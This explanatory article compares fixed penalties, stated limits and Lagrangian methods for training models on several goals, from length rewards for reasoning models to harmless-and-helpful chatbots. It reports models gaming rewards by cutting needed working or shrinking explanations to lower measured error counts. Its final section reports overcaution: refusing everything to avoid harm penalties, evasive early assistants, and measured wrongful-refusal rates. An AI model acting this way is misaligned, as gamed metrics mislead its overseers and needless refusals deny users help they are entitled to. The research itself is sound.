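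The example comes from Korshunova and Degrave's blog post *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (2021), which explains the problem with a plot of the achievable pairs of f and g. The pairs that can't improve on one without getting worse on the other make up the Pareto front. Minimising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line towards low f and low g until it is about to leave the achievable pairs, and changing the coefficient tilts the line. If the front bulges towards low values, the line last touches it at a different point for each tilt. If it bulges the other way, as the quarter circle of the cosine problem does, that point is always at one of the ends.

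Korshunova and Degrave add that real fronts usually mix both shapes, so a small change in the coefficient can make the solution jump from one part of the front to another. A designer who plots only the total during training may conclude that the coefficient is sensitive and needs more tuning.

A stated limit can reach any point on any Pareto front, because the designer can set it to that point's own value. Every minimiser of a weighted sum with positive weights also lies on the front, but only a convex front guarantees that some set of weights will reach each point. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026) set out these standard theorems in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*. They then computed fronts for structural designs, trading off quantities such as volume, stiffness and stress, and found many with gaps and inward bends. One drawback of limits,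 they note, is that the problem has no solution if the limit is stricter than any design can meet.

### Charging only for the excess

The designer can avoid the trouble in the cosine problem by penalising only the part of sin(x) above the limit, with the term c · max(0, sin(x) − 0.8). Up to x = 0.927 the total is then just cos(x), which falls to 0.6. Beyond that point the graph is an arch again, so its lowest point is at one of its ends. The total is 0.6 at x = 0.927 and 0.2c at x = π/2. Any coefficient above 3 therefore gives the right answer, x = 0.927, and a larger one doesn't push x any lower.

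The same change fixes the original railway objective. If the penalty applies only to late trains beyond the tenth, the plan with eight cancellations has a total of 8 at every value of the coefficient c, and it beats the other plans whenever c is above 0.27.

Ramirez and colleagues exempt such methods from their criticism, which concerns penalties on the whole quantity. Diouane, Gollier and Orban (2026), in *Nonsmooth exact penalty methods for equality-constrained optimization*, study the version for conditions that must hold exactly. Under standard assumptions, the solution of the constrained problem also solves the penalised one whenever the coefficient is large enough. The penalty became unpopular because it has a kink where the violation reaches zero, and ordinary methods are designed for smooth functions. Diouane and colleagues use newer algorithms that handle kinks, and on small test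 problems their solver was more reliable and efficient than an established alternative. Squaring the excess removes the kink but usually leaves a small violation at any finite coefficient.

### The Lagrangian method

Some requirements are simple enough to build in. In the cosine problem, a program could reset x to 0.927 whenever a step carried it past that value. Ramirez and colleagues recommend such direct methods where they are cheap. For large neural networks with more complicated requirements, they suggest starting with the Lagrangian method, which adjusts the coefficient during training. The optimiser works on

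f(x) + λ · (g(x) − ε)

where ε is the limit and λ is the current estimate of the multiplier. The procedure is short:

1. Start with λ at zero, so that training begins on f alone.
2. Measure g(x) and subtract ε. The difference is positive if x breaks the limit and negative if there is slack.
3. Multiply the difference by a step size and add it to λ. If λ would fall below zero, set it to zero.
4. Take one gradient step on x, treating λ as an ordinary coefficient.
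5. Go back to step 2.

The multiplier λ rises while x breaks the limit and falls when there is slack. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as "a learned price of constraint violation". A fixed penalty is the special case where the step size for λ is zero.

Here is the method at work on the smooth example, with f(x) = (x − 2)², a limit of 1 on x, and step sizes of 0.5 for λ and 0.1 for x:

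| Step | x | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.95 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.49 | 2.09 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 2.71 |
| 15 | 0.81 | 2.38 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The multiplier λ settles at 2, the coefficient that the designer would otherwise have to find by hand. It overshoots first because it grows as long as x is above the limit. When x first reaches the limit, at step 10, λ is already 2.71, and it keeps pushing x down to a low of 0.81. If training stopped at step 15, x would be lower than the limit requires.

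Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, ran into this problem when they limited the share of a network's parameters that could be active. They wanted to satisfy the limit, not minimize the share, so they reset λ to zero as soon as the network met the limit. In the small example above, this would make x reverse direction at step 11. But x would then break the limit again, because holding x at 1 takes a multiplier of 2.

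### Why the plain method can fail, and what damping adds

The swings die out in the smooth example but not in the cosine problem, because there the total is an arch for any fixed λ, and a gradient step near the balance point moves x away from it. When x is above the limit, λ rises until it is large enough to pull x down. As x falls, the sine gets steeper and the cosine gets flatter, so the pull grows stronger. By the time x passes 0.927, λ is too high, and x keeps falling until λ has dropped far enough for x to rise again.

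Ramirez and colleagues found that the plain method either oscillated or settled at one end of the range, depending on the limit. The cosine is flat at x = 0, so nothing moves x back up once λ has fallen to zero. At x = π/2 the sine is flat, so even a very large λ can't move x down.

In a follow-up post, Korshunova and Degrave compare the multiplier to the stored energy of an oscillating system and recommend damping, which Platt and Barr introduced to machine learning in 1988. The weight on the penalty becomes

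λ + k · (g(x) − ε)

where k is the damping coefficient. When x crosses to the safe side of the limit, the second term turns negative and the weight drops at once, without waiting for λ to run down.

*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that a common form of damping has the same stable solutions as the augmented Lagrangian, a method from 1969. That method adds k/2 times the squared violation to the total. In the cosine problem, this squared term bends the arch upwards around the right answer. At x = 0.927 and λ = 1.33, the second derivative of the total is −1.67 + 0.36k, so any k above about 4.63 puts the right answer at the bottom of a dip. Ramirez and colleagues used the equivalent of k = 12, and the method found the right x at every limit they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8.

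Korshunova and Degrave say that damping affects only how fast the method converges, not where it converges. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show that this holds only above a threshold. Below it, the method cannot reach some solutions, while too much damping may slow it down. For a real network nobody knows the threshold in advance, so the designer also has to tune the amount of damping.

### How much tuning a limit saves

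Ramirez and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small classification task with 400 points, half of them in class 0. The model's average predicted probability of class 0 had to be at least 70%, so it could meet the requirement only by getting some points wrong. They tried 20 coefficients from 0 to 100, then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for λ in the plain Lagrangian method. These are some of the results:

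| Number tried | As a coefficient: probability | As a coefficient: accuracy | As a step size: probability | As a step size: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50% | 100% | 60% | 96% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 100% | 70% | 84% |
| 1 | 54% | 100% | 70% | 84% |
| 2.15 | 75% | 74% | 70% | 84% |
| 4.6 | 89% | 50% | 70% | 84% |
| 100 | 100% | 50% | 70% | 84% |

None of the coefficients produced the required 70%, while 15 of the 20 step sizes did. The closest coefficient, 2.15, exceeded the requirement by five percentage points and lowered accuracy by ten points. With the five largest coefficients, the model was right about half the time, no better than if it had put every point in class 0. The five smallest step sizes failed because they raised λ too slowly to reach the target before training ended.

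Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer sweep between 1 and 2.15 might well find a coefficient that works. The natural value to try would be 1.83, where the multiplier settled. The experiment therefore shows that a good step size is much easier to find than a good coefficient, but it doesn't rule out a good coefficient. The cosine problem does rule one out, but only for problems of its shape.

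In a second experiment, Ramirez and colleagues counted the training runs needed to find a suitable penalty coefficient. The network had to recognise handwritten digits with at most 50% of its weights active, give or take one percentage point. They started with coefficients of 0.001 and 1, which left 84.5% and 25.3% of the weights active, then repeatedly tried a value in between. The next four runs gave 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0% and 46.9%, and the seventh reached 50.5%. They say the Lagrangian method can meet the limit in one run. In their timings for this kind of training, a run took 8.17 minutes with a fixed penalty and 8.30 minutes with a limit, so seven penalty runs would take about 57 minutes.

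Their training accuracy was between 99.96% and 100% in all seven runs, including the one with only 25.3% of the weights active. These figures don't support their claim that overshooting the sparsity target hurt performance. The wrong coefficients wasted time on this easy task but did no visible harm to the primary term.

Gallego-Posada and colleagues found the tuning problem more severe with a larger network on a harder set of images. More than 80% of the network stayed active as they raised the coefficient through several orders of magnitude, and then the share suddenly fell below 40%. When they stated limits instead, the network reliably ended up close to the target.

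Some evidence also comes from a much larger model. In *Universal Image Restoration via Internalized Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model to repair damaged photographs. They required its internal descriptions of the scene, the damage and the repair plan to stay close to reference descriptions. Replacing fixed coefficients with learned multipliers raised a standard measure of image fidelity from 22.75 to 23.73 decibels when the user's instructions were vague, and from 22.94 to 24.36 when they were precise. Early in training, a fixed coefficient of 1 also made the main restoration loss much higher than it was with no penalty. However, their comparison has only one row for fixed coefficients, and better-tuned coefficients might have narrowed the gap.

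### Objections

A hard limit on a quantity with no natural threshold would be arbitrary, and Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties there.

Convenience is a weak reason to choose a fixed penalty, because the Lagrangian method uses most of the same software. Korshunova and Degrave's damped version took six extra lines of code. In timings by Ramirez and colleagues, the method added about 5% to a run of a few seconds and under 2% to a run of eight minutes.

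Fixed weights also often work well enough. *AutoScale* (2025), a paper on training one network for several tasks at once, cites several large experiments in which weighted sums matched or beat more complicated methods, even though they can't reach every trade-off, but it adds that finding good weights still takes a lot of work. These experiments are good evidence for using fixed weights when a designer is willing to trade the goals against one another. Ramirez and colleagues reply that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement, and the example of the phone with too little memory supports their point.

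Instability is a more serious problem, particularly in reinforcement learning. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, report that swings in the multiplier lead agents to break safety limits during training. They reduced the swings with damping and another term that responds to how fast the violation is changing. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability as a widely recognised problem, even with a single multiplier. *CSPO* (2026) found that a standard Lagrangian method was sensitive to the step size for λ, which had seemed to matter little in the classification test. That test used two-dimensional data and measured the requirement exactly at every step, whereas a reinforcement learner has to estimate it from a limited number of noisy trials.

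A step size that is too small or too large can cause problems. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent breaks the limit if λ reacts too slowly and becomes too cautious if λ reacts too aggressively. The limit was supposed to prevent excessive caution, so a designer who switches to limits still has to monitor the primary term. The augmented Lagrangian also helps here. In tests reported by *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026), it was steadier than the standard method and reached the safety threshold much sooner.

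Ramirez and colleagues answer that these difficulties call for better methods of enforcing limits. A fixed penalty faces the same noise and awkward shapes, and shifts the difficulty to choosing the coefficient. This reply is fair if only the finished model matters. But if a robot is learning in a real workshop, every swing past the limit is a violation, so a method that produces a good final model may still be unacceptable.

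A limit may also be impossible to meet, as De Weer and colleagues warn. With the Lagrangian method, a multiplier that keeps growing is often a sign of this. A fixed penalty would produce a compromise with no such sign.

As mentioned earlier, a limit can hold on the training data but fail on new data. Ramirez and colleagues reply that requirements enforced through penalties do not necessarily carry over any better. With a limit, the designer has a number to compare with the new measurements. If the average probability in the classification task fell to 66% on new points, the designer could see that the model had missed its 70% requirement, but a coefficient of 2.15 provides no level to check against.

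## During training: when one term is easier to satisfy than the other

Even with sensible weights or a stated limit, a training run can go wrong partway through, because an optimiser tends to make its fastest progress on whichever term is easiest to improve. Reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working before they answer, are a well-studied example. Their working is often very long, so developers train many of them to be brief as well as correct. A model can shorten any answer by stopping sooner, but it has no equally simple way to make an answer correct. Training therefore usually satisfies the length requirement first, sometimes by removing working that hard questions need.

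### How a reward becomes an advantage

Most of this research uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of the group-based training described earlier. It works like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, typically 8 or 16.
2. A program scores each answer. In the simplest case, the correctness reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known solution, and the length reward is 1 if the answer stays within a limit. Otherwise they are 0.
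3. The program adds up each answer's rewards and turns the total into an advantage, (total − group average) / group standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely the totals are spread.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Here is a group of four:

| Answer | Correctness | Length | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
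| Correct and short | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The correct long answer and the wrong short one both receive a total reward of 1, so training favors neither. If a group contains only these two kinds of answer, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. If every answer to a hard question is wrong, training reinforces the short ones, as in the inaction trap.

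### The GDPO study

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used these two rewards to train three reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct (1.5, 7 and 4 billion parameters). The limit was 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Training ran for 500 steps on about 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems, with 16 answers per problem. They compared GRPO with their own method, GDPO, which normalises each reward separately before adding them.

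In the training curves for the 1.5B model, the length reward, which was easier to satisfy, reached its maximum within roughly the first 100 steps under both methods, while correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered, more under GDPO than under GRPO, but after about 400 steps it began to fall again under GRPO. At that point the average length reward was still almost perfect, but the longest answer in each batch was growing sharply.

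Liu and colleagues then tested the models with room for 32,000 tokens per answer. AIME is a difficult American competition, AMC is an easier one, and MATH is a widely used set of competition problems. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the share of answers over 4,000 tokens:

| Model and test | Original | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
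| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, MATH | 84.3%, 35.0% | 83.6%, 1.5% | 86.2%, 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AMC | 62.0%, 67.5% | 64.5%, 3.2% | 69.0%, 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, MATH | 93.6%, 26.0% | 94.1%, 0.5% | 93.9%, 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AMC | 82.9%, 57.2% | 83.8%, 0.6% | 84.0%, 0.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |
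| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 94.6%, 11.3% | 93.9%, 0.8% | 93.9%, 0.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, AMC | 84.5%, 33.9% | 85.2%, 0.7% | 84.3%, 0.1% |

On AIME, GRPO cut the share of Qwen3-4B's answers that were over-length from 71.3% to 2.5%, but accuracy fell from 63.7% to 54.6%. On MATH and AMC, accuracy held roughly steady or rose. Most of the original answers to MATH questions were already within the limit, so there was less working to cut. The comparison also mixes two effects, because the training taught the model mathematics as well as how to write shorter answers.

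Some of the loss on AIME may be unavoidable with a 4,000-token limit. But GDPO broke the limit less often than GRPO and was still more accurate, so at least the difference between their scores was avoidable. That difference was 2.3 of the 9.1 points that Qwen3-4B lost under GRPO, and 6.3 of the 6.7 points that DeepSeek-R1-1.5B lost. These figures are rough, because an AIME year has only 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 points.

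### Why a lower weight changed so little

The obvious response is to make the length reward worth less. Liu and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the correctness reward at 1. These are the AIME results, again with accuracy first and the share over the limit second:

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% |
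| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% |

At weights of 0.75 and 0.5, the share of over-length answers barely changed. Liu and colleagues conclude that weights don't reliably determine which objective takes priority when one is much easier than the other.

Comparing the rewards for short and long answers helps to explain this. If the length weight is w, a short answer earns w, plus 1 if it is right. A long answer earns only the 1 for being right. Writing more therefore increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than w. At a weight of 1, that is impossible. At 0.5, the extra working has to add more than 50 percentage points, which it probably does for few questions. At 0.25, where violations started to rise, it has to add more than 25 points. All the weights tried therefore required a large gain in accuracy to justify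 a long answer.

GRPO's accuracy on AIME rose with each reduction in the weight, from 50.2% to 53.3%, a gain of only about one more problem out of 30.

Normalisation can also cancel a coefficient altogether. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, show this for a group in which every answer is correct. Suppose two correct answers have 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, and each token costs 0.0001 points. The rewards are 0.9 and 0.7, and the advantages are 1 and −1. If each token costs a tenth as much, the rewards are 0.99 and 0.97, but the advantages are still 1 and −1, because the standard deviation has shrunk by the same factor. In general, the advantage of an answer with length L is

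−β(L − μ) / (βσ + ε)

where β is the coefficient, μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the lengths, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Unless β is also tiny, it cancels.

In a group with both right and wrong answers, the gap between them dominates the standard deviation, so the coefficient keeps its effect. Chang and colleagues therefore recommend DAPO, a variant of GRPO that trains only on mixed groups. Cancellation is only a partial explanation, because in their own test with plain GRPO, a coefficient of 0.0002 gave 4.0% higher accuracy than 0.0005 and shortened the answers by 4.4% less. Cancellation also can't explain the GDPO column above, because GDPO applies the weights after normalising.

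### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO computes separate advantages for correctness and length, each from its own average and standard deviation, then takes their weighted sum. A final rescaling across the whole batch keeps the size of the updates steady. *BalCapRL* (2026), which applies a version of this method to image captioning, proves that adding rewards before normalising gives the same signal to every answer with the same total. Normalising each reward first generally gives those answers different signals.

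Suppose a model gives 16 answers to a hard question, of which eight are short and wrong, seven are long and wrong, and one is long and correct. GRPO gives the correct answer the same advantage as the eight short ones. With equal weights and before the final rescaling, GDPO gives the correct answer an advantage of 2.87 and each short wrong answer 0.74. Because only one answer is correct, the correctness rewards have a small standard deviation, and dividing by it gives the correct answer a large advantage.

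The same arithmetic can also work against correctness. Suppose half of the 16 answers are correct and the only long answer is one of them. Its advantage is −2.87, while a wrong short answer gets −0.74. GDPO gives the most weight to whichever reward is closest to being the same for the whole group, whether or not that reward is correctness. This may be why it produced both better AIME accuracy and fewer violations.

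GDPO doesn't break every tie either. Liu and colleagues write that it would produce non-zero advantages for a group of three answers, two correct but long and one wrong but short. But with equal weights the advantages are all zero, because the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel.

GDPO still did better than GRPO in most of the researchers' comparisons. The researchers also trained models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Averaged over five runs, the 1.5B model reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. A simpler fix, leaving out the division by the standard deviation, produced no correctly formatted output. In a programming task with three rewards, models trained with GDPO passed about as many tests as those trained with GRPO, with fewer bugs and over-length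 answers.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly, and that conflicting rewards can still interfere when combined into one update. Another problem arises when every answer in a group is wrong, because the correctness part is then zero while the other part keeps its full size. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *LightningRL*, where they used separate normalisation to train models for both accuracy and speed. They discarded every group with no correct answer and every group whose answers all had nearly the same speed. Without this filter, training eventually collapsed.

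### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

A more direct remedy is to give the length reward only to correct answers. A correct short answer then scores 2, a correct long one scores 1, and a wrong answer scores 0 regardless of length.

Giving the length reward only to correct answers also makes long working score higher than short working more often. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the length reward adds 0.5 for a short answer. On some question, a short answer has a 10% chance of being right and a long one has a 30% chance. If short answers get the length reward even when wrong, they average 0.6 points and long ones average 0.3. If they get it only when correct, their average falls to 0.15, while long answers still average 0.3.

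When Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with the conditional reward, correctness dipped only slightly early in training. Under GDPO, the conditional reward raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%, but it also raised the share of over-length answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. On AMC, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 85.9% and over-length answers from 0.3% to 3.8%. On MATH, accuracy stayed at 93.9%, while over-length answers rose from 0.1% to 1.4%.

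The trade-off was much worse under GRPO, where AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% but the share of over-length answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. Lowering the ordinary length weight to 0.25 had given the same accuracy with only 4.9% of answers over the limit.

Whether it is acceptable for 12.3% of answers to exceed the limit depends on why the limit exists. If long answers merely cost more to produce, the extra 4.6 points of accuracy may well justify them. If the system cuts off every answer at 4,000 tokens, the answers that run over are useless, and a designer would want the version that almost never exceeds the limit.

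Other work supports tying the length term to correctness. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) points out that an output may be short because the task was obvious or because the model guessed, and a penalty on length alone can't distinguish the two. Rewarding length alone has a similar problem. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), a model's reasoning shrank drastically after about 70 steps of training. A reward for length stopped the shrinkage, but the model then produced repetitive nonsense up to the maximum length, and its accuracy collapsed. The proposed fix is to give the length bonus only for correct answers.

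Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, also reward only correct answers for brevity, and they add shortened copies of the model's own reasoning to each group. Averaged over five mathematics tests, their 7B model's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.2% and its answer length fell from 4,026 to 2,999 tokens. Training the same model without the length reward or the shortened copies gave 76.0% at 3,405 tokens, so the shorter answers were 0.8 points less accurate than that baseline, a loss that doesn't show up when the comparison is only with the untrained model. For a 1.5B model, the method beat both baselines.

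### Comparing correct answers only with one another

Rewarding only correct answers leaves another problem, because GRPO still compares each answer's reward with the average for the whole group. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three correct answers of 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens and three wrong ones. After a length penalty, the correct answers get rewards of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and the wrong ones get 0. The group average is 0.255, so the 4,000-token answer falls below it. Its advantage drops from about 1 without the penalty to −0.17 with it, so training makes this correct answer less likely.

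Li and colleagues' method compares the length of each correct answer only with the lengths of other correct answers. Every correct answer gets a positive weight, which is smaller for longer answers, so training never discourages a correct answer. In tests on a 7B model, this method cut the average length from 3,053 to 1,502 tokens and reduced accuracy by 2.6%. An older method with a length penalty cut the average from 2,975 to 1,841 tokens and reduced accuracy by 7.1%. The accuracy losses grew as the questions got harder.

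In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) likewise compare lengths only among correct answers, and they multiply the length penalty by the share of answers in the group that are correct. If 2 of 16 answers are right, the penalty has an eighth of its full strength. This suits cases where a correct answer is harder to produce than a short one, because it puts less pressure on the model to save tokens on questions it seldom gets right.

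They tested each part by removing it from the training of a 1.5B model. With both parts, accuracy on AIME was 26.5% at 9,616 tokens. Without the adjustment for difficulty, it fell to 21.9%, no better than the untrained model. When they kept the adjustment but compared lengths across the whole group, accuracy was 25.4% and the answers were about 1,500 tokens longer.

In their experiments, a plain linear penalty on length cut one model's answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 1,700 tokens to 224, and accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2%. Accuracy can therefore drop even on easy questions. A penalty on every token rewards a shorter answer however short the answer already is, whereas a 4,000-token limit stops rewarding cuts once the answer fits.

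Chang and colleagues penalise only the part of an answer that they consider redundant. They found that reasoning models often keep checking after they reach an answer, and that one model's first complete answer matched its final one about 96% of the time. Their penalty starts only after that first answer appears, and only if the answer is correct. Their 1.5B model's outputs became 52.8% shorter and its accuracy rose by 16.3%. But their tests cut off every output at 8,192 tokens, which lowers the score of a model that writes long outputs. On AIME, the model scored 19.2% under that cap before training with the penalty, while Liu and colleagues measured 29.8% for the same model with a much higher cap. The 29.0% it scored after training is therefore better evidence that the penalty preserved accuracy than that it improved it.

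### When rewarding only correct answers is not enough

Newer results cast doubt on how safe the conditional reward is. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained a 1.7B model for 1,200 steps with a range of length rewards. All eight methods with a continuous length term on wrong answers collapsed, meaning that accuracy and length both fell sharply. One of them penalized every answer for its length, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-question version of MATH, fell from 88.8% to 68.0% as the average length fell from 5,553 tokens to 561. Of the six cases with a length reward only for correct answers, a yes-or-no length limit, or no length reward at all, one collapsed.

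That one collapse matters most here, because the same reward had survived with a different random starting point. The untrained model scored 88.8% at 5,553 tokens, and the two runs went like this:

| Step | Run that survived | Run that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2%, 5,142 tokens | 87.8%, 4,753 tokens |
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 tokens | 87.8%, 2,778 tokens |
| 600 | 88.0%, 3,937 tokens | 80.6%, 1,634 tokens |
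| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 tokens | 67.8%, 970 tokens |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 tokens | 59.6%, 591 tokens |

Even the surviving run reached only 33.2% accuracy on OlympiadBench, a harder set of 674 problems, compared with 55.3% for the untrained model.

Lee and colleagues blame the normalisation. When all the answers being compared are equally correct, it gives a trivial difference in length the same weight as a large one, so answers of 1,000 and 1,001 tokens get the same advantages as answers of 1,000 and 3,000. They say the advantages grow without bound, but in a group of 16 none can exceed about 3.9. Their explanation also assumes that longer wrong answers are penalised more, but the formula printed for one of their main tests penalises shorter ones more. The pattern of collapses is better established than its cause, though it was observed in only one small model.

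A yes-or-no length limit gives no extra reward for shortening an answer that already meets it, and Lee and colleagues found such limits stable. That fits the GDPO study, which used this kind of limit and saw no model's length collapse. Training can still go wrong in other ways, since GRPO's correctness declined in that study after 400 steps.

Their own method rewards only correct answers and measures length against a recent average. It also adjusts the length weight during training, much as the Lagrangian method adjusts its multiplier. If average accuracy falls by two percentage points or more over 100 steps, the weight shrinks by 5% at each step, and otherwise it grows by 2%. The final model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens and stayed at 55.3% on OlympiadBench. On the hardest fifth of the MATH-500 difficulty scale, accuracy still fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

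### What to watch, and when to stop

The total reward can rise while correctness falls, so the designer should plot each reward separately. For length, it helps to plot the average length, the longest answer and the share of answers over the limit. In the GDPO study, the length reward stayed near its maximum on average while the longest answers grew longer as correctness fell.

Accuracy on hard questions needs its own curve, because an overall average can hide a drop. Under GRPO, DeepSeek-R1-7B's average over five tests rose from 68.0% to 68.3%, even though its AIME score fell by 5.2 points. Lee and colleagues' surviving run would have looked tolerable to anyone who checked only MATH-500.

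A sudden drop in answer length can be an early warning. Between steps 200 and 400, answers became 9% shorter in the run that didn't collapse, 42% shorter in the run that collapsed with the same reward, and 24% to 38% shorter in three other runs that collapsed. Accuracy in all of them was still within two points of the untrained model's. Five runs are too few to set a threshold, but a drop like this is a good reason to test the model on hard questions right away.

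Error counts can fall because answers get shorter. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to judge whether posts broke the company's rules. When the models were rewarded only for the right verdict, their explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The measured rate of factual errors fell, largely because the explanations contained fewer statements that could be wrong. If a penalty counts mistakes, the designer should also plot how many statements the model makes.

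An early dip in correctness isn't enough reason to stop, since correctness in the GDPO study dipped and then recovered. Lee and colleagues count a run as collapsed when reasoning on MATH-500 averages under 500 tokens and accuracy has been at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps in a row. This definition works for classifying runs, but it is late as a stopping rule. By step 600, their collapsing run had already lost seven points in 200 steps.

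Before training, the designer should set a floor for accuracy on hard questions and a limit on how long accuracy may stay below it. The designer should also save a copy of the model at regular intervals during the run. If accuracy stays below the floor for too long, the designer can stop the run and return to the last copy that was above it. In the run that collapsed, the copy from step 400 still scored 87.8% on MATH-500 with outputs half the original length, but the designer would have to check it on harder questions before using it. Continuing from that copy with the same reward risks the same collapse, so the next run should use a weaker length reward or a yes-or-no limit on length.

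## Training a language model to be both harmless and helpful

A chatbot that loses points for harmful text can trivially avoid the penalty by refusing every request, and a harmlessness score alone doesn't reveal this. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. An assistant that refuses only those 50 gets the same perfect harmlessness score as one that refuses all 1,000, although the second also refuses 950 ordinary requests.

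A designer needs two error rates to tell whether a model has become harmless at the expense of being helpful. Harmful compliance is the share of dangerous requests that the model fulfils, and wrongful refusal is the share of harmless requests that it refuses.

### Reward models and the first evasive assistants

There is no formula for helpfulness or harm, so developers collect human judgements and train a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict them. People usually compare two answers to the same request. The network gives each answer a score R, and training adjusts the scores so that the predicted chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

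1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is 73%. With a three-point lead, it is 95%. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to write answers with high scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

A developer can train one reward model for helpfulness and another for harm, then subtract the harm score, times a coefficient, from the helpfulness score. Alternatively, the developer can train a single reward model on comparisons of both helpfulness and harm. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used this second method at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some of their crowdworkers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful of two replies. Others tried to provoke the model and picked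 the more harmful reply. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, so they tended to favour the answer people had rated worse. A reward model trained on a mixture of the two kinds learned to judge both helpfulness and harm.

*Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's follow-up, reports that the assistant was still evasive. It often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues had also noted that picking the more harmful reply at every step explores bad behaviour thoroughly but probably isn't ideal for teaching good behaviour. In the follow-up, Anthropic aimed for an assistant that would engage with harmful requests and explain its refusals.

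Researchers then began to test for wrongful refusal directly. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes XSTest as the first dedicated test. It has 250 handwritten requests that are safe but resemble unsafe ones, as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program does. *OR-Bench* (2024) has 80,000 such requests, including a harder subset of 1,000, and adds 600 toxic requests so that a model can't do well by answering everything. Across 32 models, the correlation between safety and wrongful refusal was 0.89 (cited in *Blind Refusal*, 2026), so models that looked safer generally also refused harmless requests more often.

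### Both error rates for the same models

Weidener and colleagues measured both kinds of error in 19 models available in May 2026, using requests about protein design. Fifteen requests asked for practical help in making something more harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose. Another 47 concerned human proteins with no biosecurity flag. Each model answered every request five times. These are some of the results:

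| Model | Harmful requests not refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 76.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 52.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 89.3% | 4.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.7% | 0.4% |

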